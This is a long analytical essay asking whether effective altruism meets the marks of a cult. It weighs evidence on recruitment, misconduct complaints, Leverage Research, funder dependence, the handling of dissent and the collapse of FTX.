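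Researchers on both sides of the brainwashing debate have interests at stake. Richardson, in *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements*, points out that the theory suits parents, therapists and rival religious leaders, because it lets them explain a convert's choice without taking her beliefs seriously. Groups accused of brainwashing have just as strong an interest in research that clears them. It is therefore more useful to ask what a group does than whether it has brainwashed its members.

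### Five tests

Five features recur in this research and can be checked without a theory of brainwashing. Lalich's work suggests looking at the authority of leaders, and Zablocki's at what members lose by leaving. Coser and Hassan draw attention to control of daily life, and Lifton to intolerance of dissent. Lifton and Lalich both describe an all-embracing doctrine, which usually gives the group a special mission.

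| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of leaders | Members obey a leader even in private matters, and nobody can overrule or remove him | Members ignore leaders' advice without penalty, and boards or colleagues can replace them |
| Control of daily life | The group decides where members live, whom they see and how they spend their wages | Members make these choices themselves, and many live and work mainly among outsiders |
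| Closure to dissent | Critics lose jobs or friends, and leaders keep hostile information from members | Members criticise leaders openly, keep their positions and sometimes change what the group does |
| Cost of leaving | People who leave lose their home, income and friends, or former friends harass them | People drift away easily and stay on good terms |
| All-embracing doctrine | One set of ideas answers every important question, and members think only their group can save the world | Members apply the ideas to part of their lives and think that outsiders can do the same work |

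None of these tests has a natural threshold. Soldiers obey orders, live where the army sends them and may go to prison if they desert, but few people call an army a cult. Monks have given up even more control over their daily lives, though they are often free to leave. The case for calling a group a cult is stronger when several features occur together and reinforce each other. A leader whom nobody may criticise is much more dangerous if his followers also depend on him for housing.

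Any test for a cult also needs to be applied to other groups. One member of the movement's forum listed cult-like features, including odd vocabulary, distrust of older outsiders and generous salaries for leaders. By those criteria effective altruism looked a bit cultish, but so did most academic disciplines. If 10 per cent of people who left effective altruism lost close friends, that would mean little without the same figure for churches, political parties or start-ups. Former members may exaggerate the harm and contented members may overlook it, so evidence from only one of these groups isn't enough.

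A group can be wrong, powerful or odd without meeting any of the tests for a cult. If AI turns out to be harmless, effective altruists will have wasted a great deal of money, but people often waste money without being coerced. An industry lobby can rewrite a law without controlling its staff's lives outside work. Worrying about the suffering of shrimp is unusual, but worrying about the suffering of hens was also unusual at first.

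The answer may also differ between parts of the movement. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary and has never been to a meeting has little in common with someone whose employer, landlord and partner are all effective altruists. Abuse in one shared house would be evidence about that house, and about anyone who knew and did nothing, but it wouldn't show how most donors live. Such abuse could also exist even if thousands of donors were contented.

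## How strong is its hold on members?

Nobody has to swear an oath, pass a test or pay a fee to become an effective altruist. Most participants read about the movement, give money or go to an occasional meeting, and keep the jobs, homes and friends they already had. But a few thousand people work in the movement, and some of them also live with and date other members. Three of the five tests (control of daily life, difficulty of leaving and an all-embracing doctrine) can have different results for these two groups.

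### Recruiting students

The movement finds many of its members at universities, where local groups give away books, run discussion courses and sometimes pay for newcomers to travel to conferences. Some organisations also recruit school pupils. Cherwell reports that teenagers at the Leaf summer school ate in restaurants every night, went bowling, and compared factory farming with bioweapons in one-hour sessions. Organisers also showed them videos that glorified Sam Bankman-Fried, a few months before his company collapsed. The participants were unimpressed, because they thought earning to give was shortsighted and his villa in the Bahamas counted against him.

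Like the Unification Church, Leaf gave young recruits a lot of attention, but so do banks and law firms, and Leaf sent everyone home after ten days. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* describes two worse practices. In 2016, staff couldn't sell the tickets for a large conference they had promised, so they invented deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who hadn't checked the contents. Between 2014 and 2017, the Centre encouraged student groups to run pledge drives. Some young people promised a tenth of their income for life without anyone urging them to think it over, and some didn't know whether they could end the pledge.

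The Centre now calls the emails dishonest and recommends a temporary pledge to people who can't yet predict their finances. Pressure like this can get a student to sign a pledge, but it can't make her donate, because pledgers record their own donations and nobody collects the money.

### Work, housing and romance

No effective altruist organisation tells its supporters where to live, whom to marry or how to spend the 90% of their income that remains after the pledge. 80,000 Hours suggests careers, but nobody has to follow its advice. The evidence for control comes mostly from places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where a member may find a job, a room, friends and a partner through one small network.

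TIME investigated this network in 2023, interviewing more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women described sexual misconduct, ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. Much of it happened in the Bay Area, and some in other states and overseas. The magazine checked the accounts with other people involved and with friends the women had told soon afterwards, and compared them with messages from the time. It did not name most of the accused men, at the women's request, so the accounts are hard for outsiders to test.

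Several women blamed the mixing of work and sex. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at the movement's conferences, told TIME that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to talk her into polyamorous relationships, and shamed her for refusing. Another woman said an influential man had arranged her flight to Britain for a job interview, and that she was surprised to find she was expected to stay in his home. She said he told her there that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a prominent figure in the movement in Oxford, later identified himself as this man. He said he also regretted how he had expressed attraction to people in the movement on four other occasions.

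Many members of both sexes gladly choose polyamory, and it isn't in itself evidence of control. It becomes a problem when a woman has to worry that turning a man down could hurt her chances of getting her next job.

TIME also describes a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021, a former girlfriend of one of the house's two leaders accused him of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned against the co-leader. He denied both allegations. Of the two leaders, only he eventually resigned.

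The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One of them guessed that between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, and calculated that the chance of living with at least one offender was between 27 and 96 per cent. The calculation is correct for a house of about 31 people, but it didn't help the residents decide what to do about the man who had been accused, because it didn't take the accusation into account.

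Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and some about serious harassment. She doubted that the movement itself was to blame, since every social group has this problem. Her count can't show whether she is right, because it leaves out unreported incidents. In a community of 10,000 people, 20 complaints a year is one for every 500 members, but if nine in ten incidents go unreported, there is one incident for every 50 members.

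The women have a stronger case about what happened after they complained. The Centre for Effective Altruism concedes that its staff heard concerns about Cotton-Barratt in 2021, and that talking to him and some of his colleagues wasn't an adequate response. Its parent charities hired a law firm to investigate his conduct and how the staff had handled it. The Centre has since strengthened its policies. Wise also broke confidentiality by accident in two other cases.

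The new policies didn't prevent another failure. In November 2024 a member of the Centre's staff sent its personnel department and several managers, including the chief executive, a document about a colleague that included an account of her rape. The rape had nothing to do with the movement. Nobody opened an investigation until she complained nine months later. A first inquiry classed the document as harassment but left her sharing an office with the man who wrote it, and she resigned. On appeal, a second outside investigator classed it as sexual harassment under British law and found that the Centre hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The chief executive has apologised publicly, and the man no longer works there.

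These cases show that some influential men behaved badly and that the movement's main organisation was slow to protect women. They are much weaker evidence of a cult, because an organisation can ignore harassment without controlling its members' lives, as a bank might with its staff. But a bank clerk can usually go home to people who don't work for the bank. A member whose housemates, friends and boss all know the man she is accusing has fewer people she can ask for help, even though no leader arranged it that way.

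### Leverage Research

One group on the movement's edge came much closer to controlling its members. Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, which had almost 45 people at its peak, in 2011 to study psychology and society, among other things. Its researchers developed "Connection Theory", which was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", resolving to tell the truth and then stating what they "really" believed.

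For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups. Someone who "belief-reported" not loving a partner might end the relationship over a moment's irritation. Some of Leverage's teams did ordinary work, such as developing a cryptocurrency, but others held "debugging" sessions of six hours or more, in which a trainer tried to fix a colleague's thinking. A trainer might be unable to sleep because her own sessions had given her panic attacks. Members began using "demons" as a metaphor for thoughts that pass between people, and many came to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around other people's demons, and factions eventually fought each other with rituals.

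Brennan is a rationalist who knew some of the interviewees well, which helped them speak frankly but makes the account less detached. They said no single person was to blame, and that everyone in the worst teams was both victim and perpetrator.

In 2021 a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published an account of her time at Leverage, and Leverage held an inquiry. According to the findings quoted in *Leverage Research*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, the investigator contacted 45 people and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 described their experience as positive overall, though most also thought Curzi was trying to describe hers honestly. Leverage concluded that three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences. That estimate could easily be too low, because the investigator sat on the board of Leverage's sister company, Paradigm Academy, and the people who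 had suffered most may have been among the 30 who were not interviewed.

Leverage had close ties to effective altruism in the early years. It set up a project to start local groups and ran the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014, according to Hesketh-Rowe, who headed the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018 and later joined Leverage. The Centre took over the conferences in 2015 and turned them into EA Global. A few people worked on projects for both organisations at once.

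In 2016 two of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American staff ran the Pareto Fellowship for about 20 young people, most of them students. Leverage and Paradigm provided the location and much of the teaching, which some fellows learned only when they arrived at Leverage's house. A staff member leading the programme appeared to be planning a romance with one of the fellows. The Centre says its leaders weren't following their American team closely and should have intervened sooner.

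The two organisations were also rivals. Hesketh-Rowe apologises for Leverage's "adversarial" approach and explains that Leverage ran its own conferences because it thought others weren't doing enough to build the movement. Working with Leverage divided the Centre's staff, and the two organisations haven't worked together since 2018. Leverage's original collaboration broke up in 2019.

The Centre never ran Leverage, but it sent young people there under its own name. Leverage's worst teams fit the description of a controlling group quite well, because they claimed to understand members' minds better than the members did. But those teams included a few dozen people at most, and their methods never became normal practice in effective altruism.

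### What it costs to leave

A controlling group deliberately makes it harder to leave, for example by cutting members off from their families, and can then demand more from those who stay. Effective altruist organisations don't do this. Somebody who stops donating or attending meetings faces no formal penalty. The writer in Cherwell drifted away but still wants a career that does good, and thinks the movement may have done its job.

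But members can make it hard for themselves to leave. An accountant who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities can simply cancel a direct debit if she loses faith in effective altruism. A researcher who studies AI risk on a grant, rents a room from one colleague and is dating another may have to look for a new job, home and partner all at once. Nobody set out to trap him, but he has much more reason than the accountant to put up with bad treatment.

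People who complain can suffer similar losses even if they don't want to leave. One woman told TIME that after she accused a man of sexual coercion, friends broke off contact in messages so alike that it was "as if there was a template". The person advising on her complaint had been romantically involved with the accused man.

Leaving is also harder for people who have less to fall back on. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, largely because some feel secure enough to push back or leave. Many members of the worst rationalist groups were ill, unemployed or barely able to afford a bed in the Bay Area. Some were transgender people whose families had rejected them. Daniel could push back or leave much more easily if he had savings and a sister with a spare room.

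Survey data suggest that few current members expect to leave. In the 2024 community survey, 85.9 per cent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, 9.4 per cent put the chance at about even, and 4.7 per cent thought it unlikely. They are less enthusiastic about the community itself. Rethink Priorities surveyed members between December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed, and found an average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, with only about 12 per cent giving a 9 or a 10. That is mediocre for a community people have chosen to join, and it suggests that they don't feel obliged to feign enthusiasm, as members of a cult might.

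These surveys miss most of the people who have left. By Gleiberman's account, people who opposed the emphasis on AI left after 2018, and they are unlikely to have answered in 2024. Suppose 1,000 people join and 400 leave, and a survey finds that 90 per cent of the remaining 600 are content. If a quarter of the leavers had been content, the share of content people among all who joined would be 64 per cent. Asking members whether they expect to stay also doesn't measure how many actually stay.

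The average donation doesn't show how many people keep the pledge either. Pledgers gave an average of about $5,000 in 2024. That would be the average if they all earned $50,000 and kept the pledge, but also if half gave $10,000 and the other half had stopped giving.

People also lose a lot when they leave other careers and causes. A doctor who leaves medicine at 35 abandons more than ten years of training. In the United States, a computerised match assigns most new doctors to a hospital, and so to a city. Political activists often find their friends and partners in the party, and Britain's Labour Party can expel a member for supporting a rival candidate. Nobody can expel anyone from effective altruism, although the Centre can keep people out of its conferences.

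By these standards, Priya would lose almost nothing by leaving, and Daniel may lose about as much as a party worker who falls out with the party. The doctor could leave her hospital and apply to hundreds of others where nobody knows her, but Daniel would have a harder time finding another job in his field because it has few employers and many of them know each other.

### A mission to save the world

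Effective altruism can affect a person's career, donations, diet and choice of friends, and some members think very few people are working to prevent the end of the world. Cherwell quotes an estimate by 80,000 Hours that the movement could eventually do as much good as cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 to 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours calls the estimate extremely rough. But anyone who believed it would think recruiting another student was among the most important things a person could do, and might be tempted to invent a deadline.

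A belief like this can be exhausting. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early shared house for rationalists. He told Brennan that he used to get up in the morning by reminding himself that the "lightcone", roughly the future that humans could still affect, depended on his learning to program. "You burn out on it eventually," he said. But before it wore him out, the belief helped him become less depressed and learn skills he could use elsewhere.

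It can also make people easy to exploit. Brennan describes the leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, who convinced some followers that he was a genius and would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. If he was right, almost any sacrifice of their time and money would be worthwhile. One interviewee said that "something, something dead babies" can justify a lot.

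Many scholars of abusive groups think that isolation and lack of sleep cause most of the harm and that the beliefs are excuses. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the beliefs instead. The most extreme example is the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community who believed that one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. Almost no effective altruist believes anything similar, but the example shows that a doctrine can be dangerous even to people who rarely meet other believers.

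An idea can also trouble someone without a group pressing it on him. Levov first heard the story of the drowning child in a talk near the farm where he worked. He and his friends criticized effective altruism throughout the walk afterwards, and he tried hard to forget it, but it kept bothering him. His discomfort differs from the guilt that Lifton described, because nobody was checking whether he met a standard. Singer's argument is meant to make comfortable people uneasy, and if it is sound, their unease is justified.

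For most people who take part, the doctrine leaves many big questions open. It doesn't tell them whether there is a God, and they disagree even about how much the distant future matters. Somebody who pays for malaria nets through GiveWell usually knows that health ministries and the Red Cross hand them out too. Even in AI safety, the movement's funders pay outsiders to do the work, which suggests they don't think only believers can do it.

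Members' daily work also matters. Brennan found that groups mostly stayed healthy when they wrote software, published papers or built things, and went wrong when they spent ten hours at a time analysing one another's motives. A charity that distributes nets has to count them, so it will find out if its theory of the world is badly wrong. Most effective altruist organisations do work of the first kind, though some AI research is tested much less against evidence that could prove it wrong.

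The mission weighs most on people who expect AI to cause human extinction soon. A surgeon is right to believe that lives depend on her, but when her shift ends, another surgeon takes over. People who think humanity has only a few years left may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist, yet many of them don't have the skills for AI research or policy. Brennan describes them drifting from one small grant to the next, collecting rejections, or joining any project that will have them. They may be right about AI, but on this test they come closer than anyone else in the movement to the members of a cult, and they are also the most likely to depend on the movement for their rent.

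## Who holds power, and can members dissent?

People who make their living from effective altruism usually depend on a handful of grant-makers. The movement has no leader to obey, so the last two tests, authority of leaders and closure to dissent, are mostly about what these grant-makers can get people to do and what happens to anyone who criticises them.

### How much comes from one donor?

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, directed over $1 billion in 2025. GiveWell directed another $299 million from other sources. Coefficient Giving supplied about 77 per cent of the combined total, but its share of all the movement's funding is lower because that total excludes smaller funders and people who give directly to charities. Estimates for the whole movement are unreliable. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reported a steady fall in grants since 2022, then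 added data that changed some of its conclusions.

Some causes depend on Coefficient Giving much more than others. It gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). It is probably the world's largest funder of work against factory farming, and it is almost the only major funder of groups that encourage effective giving. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that it gives those groups about $7 million a year.

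Global health used to depend less on Coefficient Giving, which supplied only 30 per cent of the money GiveWell directed in 2025. But if Coefficient Giving gives the $1 billion it has promised for 2026, and individual donors give GiveWell as much as in 2025, it will supply about two-thirds of their combined total. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* expresses support for the grant but concern about the concentration of funding.

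A laboratory that gets 80 per cent of its income from one funder might have to close if that funder leaves, while a charity with ten equal funders would lose only a tenth of its budget. Some grantees faced this risk in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to leave several small fields and, by default, not to enter new ones. The fields made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, but a grantee working in one of them could lose nearly all its income. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees for the surprise.

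The decision also showed that the couple could overrule their advisers. A member replying in *lukeprog's Quick takes* recalled that Good Ventures used to approve almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He argues in a podcast that concern for the main funder's public image has stifled Open Philanthropy (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*).

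Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the funding may be shrinking, since Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025. A smaller share would protect grantees if the couple changed their minds, but the same staff would still choose most of the grants.

### Obedience and dependence

Cult followers typically obey a leader because they think he is entitled to command them. A grantee who does what a funder wants can look the same from outside, but she does it because she needs the money, and she would stop if she found another funder. This kind of dependence is not typical of a cult, and many university researchers and small suppliers to supermarkets are in the same position.

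Most of the evidence about effective altruism shows dependence on funders. Open Philanthropy admits in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that it doesn't get much pushback by default. When its staff mention that they like an activity, a grantee will occasionally submit a major proposal for it, even when she has good reasons to think it's a bad idea. Staff try to draw out criticism with anonymous surveys and by asking what people would complain about at the water cooler.

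A writer who has worked for charities inside and outside effective altruism thinks deference to funders is unusually strong inside it. The writer describes an organisation that made a major change of strategy after about three sentences of feedback from a funder, but withholds the names, so outsiders can't check the story. The head of a charity that gets only a minority of its money from the movement found such stories bizarre and, after 11 years in the field, could hardly think of a situation in which they would defer to a funder who knew less about the work.

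The same writer describes two leaders of organisations who said they didn't fully understand an argument but had moved a long way towards it because a funder believed it. This goes beyond dependence, because the leaders changed their beliefs as well as their plans. Suppose ten researchers say a project is promising, but eight of them have copied the funder's opinion. A newcomer will think she has heard ten opinions when she has heard three. The funder's view already determines which projects get money, so it counts twice if others adopt it too.

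Members also defer to a few thinkers, above all MacAskill. *The sad decline of effective altruism* criticizes members for following him uncritically, first into longtermism and now into "AGI preparedness", his work on how the world should prepare for very powerful AI. He clearly has a lot of influence over what members discuss, but much less over what they conclude, since the 2024 survey found them still divided about the long-term future after years of hearing his arguments. Nobody has produced evidence that he or any other leader tells members how to run their private lives.

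Gatekeepers matter more to people who want a career in effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism chooses who attends EA Global, where job and grant applicants meet people who might hire or fund them. People it turns away can still donate, start a charity or apply to a local conference, but they will find it harder to get to know grant-makers.

### Wytham Abbey

In 2022 Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and retreats. The house had been on the market for £15 million, and published figures for the purchase price range from $18.5 million to $20 million. Few members knew about the decision until afterwards. Two years later Effective Ventures put the house up for sale at $8 million, according to *The sad decline of effective altruism*, whose author thinks it had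 been used very little.

That was an asking price, so the final loss may have been different. If the house sold for $8 million, Effective Ventures lost between $10.5 million and $12 million, before running costs. At GiveWell's past average of about $4,300 per life saved, that money could have saved roughly 2,400 to 2,800 lives.

Effective altruists ask ordinary donors to compare their favourite charity with malaria nets, but members had no chance to ask Effective Ventures for the same comparison before it bought a manor house. They could criticise the purchase freely only afterwards. In defence of the purchase, owning a venue can be cheaper than hiring one, and buyers usually keep negotiations private.

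### Pressure over a paper

Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existing ways of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which measures a catastrophe largely by the loss of a future in which technologically advanced beings settle the cosmos. They think it is dangerous for a small group with such unusual views to decide which risks humanity should run.

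The pair published the 28th version of the paper. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer wrote on the movement's forum that the pair had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments about whether to publish. Senior scholars told them privately that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might lose funding from the movement. Some of these scholars tried to stop the paper, she says, largely because they were afraid of offending funders. She added that she didn't know whether the fear was justified, and that many other effective altruists had disagreed respectfully and improved the paper.

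In *How democratic is effective altruism really*, a forum discussion, a member suggests that the paper may simply not have been very good, in which case reviewers were right to advise against publishing it. That could explain harsh reviews but not warnings about funders, since the paper's quality doesn't depend on who funds the field. However, Cremer didn't name the senior scholars, so readers have only her account.

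In Cremer's account, the scholars guessed what funders would dislike and passed on the warning themselves, without any funder threatening anyone. MacAskill publicly replied that he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for more criticism of the movement's ideas, including his own. That offer can only partly address the problem, because an applicant whose grant is refused seldom learns the real reason, so neither she nor anyone she warns can tell whether her opinions counted against her.

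### Anonymous critics

In January 2023 about ten members anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of the movement more than 20,000 words long. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They feared that if they signed it, they would damage their careers, be kept out of the movement's events and lose future grants.

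They distinguished shallow criticism, such as saying that a programme deserves a rating 12 per cent higher, from deep criticism, such as saying that the whole rating method is wrong, that a prominent person is mistaken or that capitalism is part of the problem. They thought the movement was very good at listening to shallow criticism and bad at listening to deep criticism. They also complained that employers look for "value-aligned" applicants. Employers seem to mean people who accept longtermism, a broadly utilitarian outlook and the usual methods for comparing causes, but somebody could reject all three and still want to do the most good.

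The critics' evidence about conflicts of interest is more specific. In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's grant-making funds, disclosed that several grants had gone to grant-makers' housemates and friends. The fund promised stricter rules, but the critics say it then seems to have stopped publishing these disclosures.

One commenter replied that the proposed reforms would turn effective altruism into ordinary left-wing environmentalism, and that people were using the collapse of FTX to promote unrelated changes. This argument took place on a forum run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations being criticised. A group closed to dissent would probably not have hosted it, but the ten writers did not trust that openness enough to use their names.

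Another complaint is about the forum's voting system. An established user's vote can count up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's, and the site hides comments whose score falls too low. If 13 newcomers upvote a comment and two established users each take off 9 points, its score is minus 5. In a 2025 analysis of conformity and democracy in the movement, the blogger Bob Jacobs argued that popular users can use this power to promote their allies and bury dissent.

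Weighted votes help experienced readers filter out spam, but they also favour people who are already popular. Criticism still appears on the forum, which had about 490 posts tagged as criticism of effective altruism when Jacobs wrote.

Torres reports worse treatment, including threats from anonymous accounts. An anonymous 2022 article, later reposted on the forum, accuses Torres of harassment. It alleges that Torres used fake accounts and kept contacting two writers from outside the movement after they made clear that they wanted no contact. The article's writer condemns the threats against Torres, and claims to have donated to malaria charities but never to have been much involved in effective altruism. Because the reported threats and the accusations against Torres both came from anonymous people, none of this is good evidence about how the movement's leaders treat critics.

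Torres says they co-wrote an early version of "Democratising Risk" and were forcibly removed from it because somebody told Cremer and Kemp not to work with Torres. Cremer replied that nobody had told her that, though somebody might have told Kemp. She said the paper had changed completely since the early draft, and that Torres had agreed to leave.

### Paying for criticism

A 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism drew 341 entries, and the judges, several of whom had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism, awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won $25,000 for rebuilding GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and showing that it lacked a proper analysis of uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for questioning an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for a new approach to population ethics.

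Some of the smaller prizes went to criticism of powerful organisations. One winner listed failings in the Centre's own work with local groups. Another examined the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform in the United States, and estimated that this spending had done less good than its grants for global health.

A reader replying to Jacobs objects that most of the winning entries weren't really criticisms of effective altruism. Bates and Lin, for example, questioned particular estimates but not the movement's basic aims. A commenter on *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* points out that a pseudonymous warning about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires won no prize, a few months before FTX collapsed. However, one of the judges recommended it afterwards.

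In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, another judge, who read 170 entries, gives a different explanation: most critics repeat points that others have made since 2011, and many academics attack a version of the movement that is years out of date. The judge thinks really fundamental criticism works slowly, by changing what readers notice, until about three years later they have become different people and no longer remember the essay. Holden Karnofsky once thought critics should focus on the community because the core ideas were solid, but he later changed his mind.

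If the judge is right, any contest will tend to reward corrections that readers can accept immediately. But the theory is also convenient, because a movement that never changed could use it as an excuse.

GiveWell did respond to detailed criticism. It held a contest for critiques of its work, which drew 49 entries, and paid another $20,000 for the critique that had inspired the contest, as GiveWell's *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* reports. Its analysis for a 2026 grant for nets in Congo included a range of possible results, which is the kind of analysis Bates had found missing. That doesn't prove that Bates's criticism caused the change.

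### Which reforms happened?

Critics of how the movement is run can cite much less. The table lists the main changes that Cremer and the anonymous writers proposed.

| Proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pay people to criticise the movement | Adopted, through contests |
| Rely less on a few technology billionaires | Partly adopted: Coefficient Giving has found more donors but still dominates several causes |
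| Protect people who report wrongdoing | Partly adopted: the Centre has strengthened its policies on misconduct |
| Split large funders into smaller ones | Not adopted |
| Let members or random panels help choose grants | Debated but not adopted |
| Let members elect and remove leaders | Not adopted |
| Give every forum user an equal vote | Not adopted |

The movement has merged funders rather than splitting them up. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the main conferences, has also made grants since it took over EA Funds. But the break-up of Effective Ventures has spread power out a little, since 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can no longer share a parent charity.

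Cremer's plan for choosing grants was fairly cautious. She suggested starting with small sums in an uncontroversial cause and testing different voting methods, with experts involved throughout. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would review an existing committee's decisions. She wanted members to make funding decisions collectively within five years.

A forum member called large-scale democratic control of the movement's funds "at best confused and at worst highly destructive". One practical problem is deciding who gets a vote, since the movement has no membership roll. People who have only looked at the Centre's website might choose very differently from people who work in the movement, and anyone could sign up a few thousand friends before a vote. These are good objections to handing over the whole budget, but much weaker ones to experimenting with a small sum or letting a random panel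 publish its opinion of grants a committee has already made.

In *How democratic is effective altruism really*, one member calls the earlier debate "inconclusive". The proposals had many supporters and opponents, but the few people who could have acted on them either weren't convinced or had other priorities. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said publicly that he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, thought it would be ridiculous to blame him alone, but was annoyed that he admitted the mistake only after the collapse.

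Most of the rejected reforms would take decisions away from the people who now make them, whereas GiveWell can correct a spreadsheet without anybody losing power. Members can't force these reforms because they have no vote and most of the money isn't theirs. Even if members elected the whole board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Moskovitz and Tuna could still give their fortune to whatever they liked.

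## What did the collapse of FTX show?

Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's other donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. That month his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and it emerged that he had been spending its customers' money. Critics make three separate charges: that the movement's reasoning led him to steal, that its leaders ignored warnings about him, and that they gained by promoting him.

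### From earning to give to prison

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2013 and persuaded him to take up earning to give, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. In autumn 2017, Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, and so were the main backers. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

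Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019. In 2022 its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan said customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*). He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

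Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid $26,786,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate. That was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, as Robinson (2023) explains in *EV updates*. Another grantee, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, announced its repayment in *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

### Double or nothing

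In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and had said very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He wanted to be sure that the two Earths wouldn't interact, but he didn't refuse to play. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022)).

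Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Someone who maximises expected value will play again after every win, because each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent. She is therefore certain to lose everything eventually. At these odds, a gambler who wanted her money to grow over the long run would stake only 2 per cent of it on each round, but Cowen's game requires players to stake everything every time.

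Bankman-Fried wasn't the only person in the movement who talked this way. The 80,000 Hours podcast called his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational". Its example compared $1 billion for certain with a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion, which is worth $1.5 billion on average. The host's later *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* defends the claim that a second billion is worth much less to somebody who spends it on himself than to somebody who gives it away.

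That's true for a small donor, but a donor with billions soon runs out of the best opportunities. In his argument for splitting a budget, Karnofsky supposed that ten times the money does only twice the good. On that assumption, $15 billion does about 2.3 times as much good as $1 billion, so a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion is worth less than a quarter as much as a guaranteed $1 billion.

### Did the reasoning lead to the fraud?

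A taste for risk doesn't explain theft, because a reckless person can gamble with their own money. At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan mentioned Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth", but he also said that Bankman-Fried had no right to use customers' funds (Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*).

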